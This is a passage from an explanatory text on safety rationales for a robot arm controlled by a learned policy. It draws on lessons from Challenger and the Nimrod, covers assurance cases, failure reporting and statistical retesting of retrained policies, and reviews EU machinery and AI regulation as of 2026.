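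The person who signs needs the authority to stop the arm and should not be the developer whose deadline depends on it. Price can also object specifically to the line about restarting the arm, for example by asking for a second restart button before she signs.

### The Challenger joint

Engineers can describe a danger correctly in a critical items list and still leave it unfixed. The Shuttle's solid rocket boosters came in segments, and each joint between them had two rubber O-rings to hold back the burning gas. NASA at first rated the joint criticality 1R because the second ring was meant to seal it if the first leaked. Tests showed that pressure bent the joint open, so the second ring might not seal. In the list entry of 17 December 1982, NASA rated the joint criticality 1, with no effective backup.

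The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, reported that a component of this kind did not meet the fail-safe requirement and needed a waiver before it could fly. Glynn Lunney, the Shuttle programme manager, approved the new rating on the basis of a telephone conversation with the booster project manager. The commission found that he did not convene the board that controlled the programme's requirements. L. Michael Weeks approved the waiver on 28 March 1983.

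On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a booster joint and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The list had included this failure mode, with the correct severity, for more than three years. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and the contractor first failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history, recounts the finding that managers who knew or should have known of the hazard did not inform senior Shuttle officials.

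The Shuttle's 24 flights before the accident may have made the risk look smaller than it was. By the same calculation as for the arm's clean trials, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 12%. Engineers had also found eroded O-rings after several of those flights, so not all of them were clean.

NASA cites another case as a good use of the list. After technicians found contamination in a bearing of a Shuttle main engine, an independent team used the failure analyses to assess the risk and judged the engine safe. The engine later flew many missions. Using an independent team was better than relying on a telephone call. The successful missions are much weaker support for the decision, because the booster joint had a similar record until January 1986.

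An expiry date might not have helped. In 1985, after gas burned through a seal in a booster nozzle joint, NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights, which barred them until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. The booster project manager waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last one. For the example robot, each renewal should therefore require evidence collected since the last signature, and someone more senior should decide on a second renewal if the design has not changed.

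### Linking the rationales in an assurance case

Separate rationales can conflict, or depend on the same part without anyone noticing. If four critical rows rely on relays K1 and K2, each rationale may look reasonable on its own even though damp in one cabinet could undermine all four. An assurance case combines the rationales into a single structured argument. It starts with a top-level claim, such as "the arm can work beside one person under the stated conditions", then gives narrower claims, the reasons they support the top one, and the evidence for each. The arm's assurance case would have one narrower claim for each critical row, one about causes shared between rows, and one about how thoroughly the team searched for missing rows.

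A group at the University of York published a method for the machine-learning part of such a case in 2021. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument with its evidence:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that someone can measure.
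3. Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
4. Justify how the developer trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model on data that the developer did not use.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements after installation, and that the system can cope with its errors.

AMLAS suits a crack detector better than it suits the VLA. In the second stage, the team might require the detector to reject 99% of jars with a crack longer than 5 mm (invented figures), and a tester can check this on a set of stored photographs. Stored images are not enough to verify the VLA, because each movement changes what the cameras record next. In the row about the hand, the team can assign the whole safety requirement to the light curtain at the first stage, which makes the remaining stages of AMLAS unnecessary.

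Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because people write them to argue that a system is safe. She argues that this invites confirmation bias, and that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her argument. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying.

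One disaster doesn't show that safety cases do more harm than good, and a plain FMEA can have the same bias. The team can counter this bias with little effort by asking an engineer who did not write the rationale to write an opposing one, explaining how the arm will crush a hand despite the curtain. The engineer might point out that a tall worker can lean over the top beam, or that a cleaner could unbolt the crate and put it back 30 cm nearer the beams. Each objection then needs a test, a change to the design or an entry under "not covered".

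### When a rationale lapses

A rationale applies only to the robot and the conditions it describes. Intertek (2025), a certification company, warns that people overlook software and model updates when they consider robot safety. The ISO/IEC report notes that when systems keep learning in use, their behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. The table lists four events that should end a rationale before its expiry date.

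| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | All trial results for the policy, and the calibration of any monitor that reads its outputs | Repeat the trials for each row that gives the policy credit; confirm that speed, reach and stopping time are within the old limits |
| New or moved camera | What the policy sees, and the effects of a camera fault | Repeat the camera-fault trials and the site's acceptance test |
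| New task or object | The phases, the severities and the operating conditions | Write new rows first, then revise the old ones |
| Severe failure that has no row | The claim that the search was thorough | Stop the arm until someone has checked whether the existing safeguards would have prevented the harm |

A change of task can go unnoticed because the weights and cameras stay the same. If the worker types "move the jars to the shelf, biggest first", the arm may reach across the crate in a way that nobody has tested. The site can prevent this by letting workers choose only from a fixed list of instructions.

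The fourth event depends on someone reporting the failure. Engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which the US military introduced in 1985. In this closed loop, a person reports each failure on a standard form, an analyst finds the cause, and the team corrects it and checks that the failure does not return.

For a learned policy, the robot should supplement the description on the form by automatically saving the version of the weights, the instruction, the random seed, and the images and joint readings from the last minute. An engineer can then replay the recorded inputs. If the policy produces the same wrong movement, the error is in the policy. If it doesn't, the engineer should look at delayed images, the computer or the motors. The system should also keep a running count of cycles, because six reports in 1,000 cycles and six in 100,000 require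 different responses.

Near-miss reports are needed too, because a slipping jar that a worker catches shows the same policy error as one that lands on a worker's foot. Workers will report near misses only if doing so takes no more than a few seconds. A button that saves the last minute of data would be enough.

The last step of the loop is harder for a policy than for a relay. If the team corrects the failure by retraining the policy, the replay may show that the old error is gone, but a failure the site had already accepted may have become more frequent.

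### Testing whether a new policy is worse

Suppose the old policy lets go of a jar too high above the shelf in 5% of staged trials, and the team wants to know whether the retrained policy does so more often. With a conventional test that allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 110 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it needs about 1,800 trials of each.

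Checking the results as they come in and stopping once the difference looks convincing invalidates the test. Someone who checks ten times at regular intervals, using the 5% threshold each time, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

David Snyder, Asher Hancock and colleagues addressed this problem in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) with STEP, a test that lets a team check the results after every trial. The team first sets a limit on the risk of a false alarm and a maximum number of trials. The program then computes which combinations of successes and failures are strong enough evidence to stop, keeping the total risk within the limit however often the team checks. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

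STEP tests whether one policy succeeds more often than another. To check for a deterioration, the team tests whether the old policy succeeds more often than the new one. If the test stops and finds that it does, the new policy is probably worse, and the team can reject it early. If the test reaches the maximum number of trials without a result, the team has not shown that the policies are equally good, because it may have run too few trials to detect a difference. This is likely when failures are rare.

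A STEP comparison can therefore justify rejecting a new policy, but renewing the rationale requires the new policy to meet the rationale's stated limit in its own trials. If the rationale relies on early releases in at most 1% of cycles, the new version needs 300 cycles of its own without an early release.

### Standards in late 2026

Safety standards for machine controls predate learned policies. Intertek points out that ISO 13849 and its counterpart IEC 62061 call for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat. This is a good reason to apply them to the light curtain and relays instead of the VLA.

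ISO 10218:2025 is still the main standard for the arm itself. Its legal presumption of conformity comes from the Machinery Directive, which ends in January 2027. A manufacturer who plans to sell the arm after that should check that the EU has also listed the standard under the new regulation.

TR 5469 deals with AI directly and distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The light curtain and the VLA are an example of the latter. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, so a team can't claim to comply with it. A follow-up specification, TS 22440, is in preparation. Its third part, which contains examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence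 — Functional safety and AI systems*.

ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for humanoids that lose stability, will also cover four-legged machines and other robots that have to balance, but an arm bolted to the floor does not need it. In a February 2026 report by ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

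### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but six categories always need an outside assessor. Two of the six concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). One covers safety components sold separately, and the other systems built into a machine.

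The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or it could also include frozen networks, whose weights no longer change. Intertek, which sells certification and would gain from the broader reading, supports it in another 2025 article, arguing that a frozen network's behaviour also came from training and can be just as hard to predict. Gowling WLG likewise writes that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need an outside assessor. Bill Murphy, a lawyer at the safety-equipment maker Pilz, takes a similar view in *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026).

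The regulation's wording gives some support to the narrow reading. A passage quoted by IBF Solutions requires manufacturers to consider hazards they can foresee at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. A frozen network has no intended evolution after the sale. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a manufacturer that uses a frozen network as a safeguard would be wise to plan for an outside assessor, because a wrong guess could leave it with machines it is not allowed to sell.

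The dispute matters only if machine learning performs a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk. The example robot relies on a light curtain to protect the hand and uses its VLA to move jars. If the team instead relied on a learned monitor to stop the arm, that monitor would perform a safety function. The choice of safeguard in the rationale can therefore determine whether the robot needs an outside assessor.

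### What the 2026 omnibus changed

On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the first annex to the EU's AI Act. Only a few of the act's articles now apply directly to safety-related AI in machines, which would otherwise have had to meet all the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering risk management, data, logging, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

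In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, critics are concerned about the removal of machinery from Section A, because workers may be injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. There will be a gap of about 18 months between the start of the Machinery Regulation and the deadline for its AI requirements. But the omnibus also delayed the AI Act's rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have closed the gap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the general health and safety requirements still apply in the meantime, and that the real level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

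The AI Act also defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation, including a component whose failure endangers people even if it serves another purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats purpose and consequence as alternative tests. The VLA could meet the consequence test, since its errors can crush a hand. It would probably still not count as high-risk, because the product must also need an outside assessment, and an ordinary robot arm with a conventional light curtain does not appear to need one.

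### Retraining and the law

Murphy explains that someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for that change. Under the regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

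Suppose the owner of the arm retrains the policy for larger jars. The owner has probably become a manufacturer in law if the arm now swings out beyond the crate and this requires a second light curtain wired into the stop circuit, but probably not if the new policy only drops more jars and the existing catch tray can hold them. In both cases, the trial results for the old policy do not apply to the new one, so any rationale that relied on them is no longer valid.

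Murphy also describes a duty to keep a log of software changes for five years after each upload. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) adds that machines with self-evolving behaviour must record their safety-related decisions. A site that saves the version of the weights and the last minute of data with every failure report will already have much of this material.
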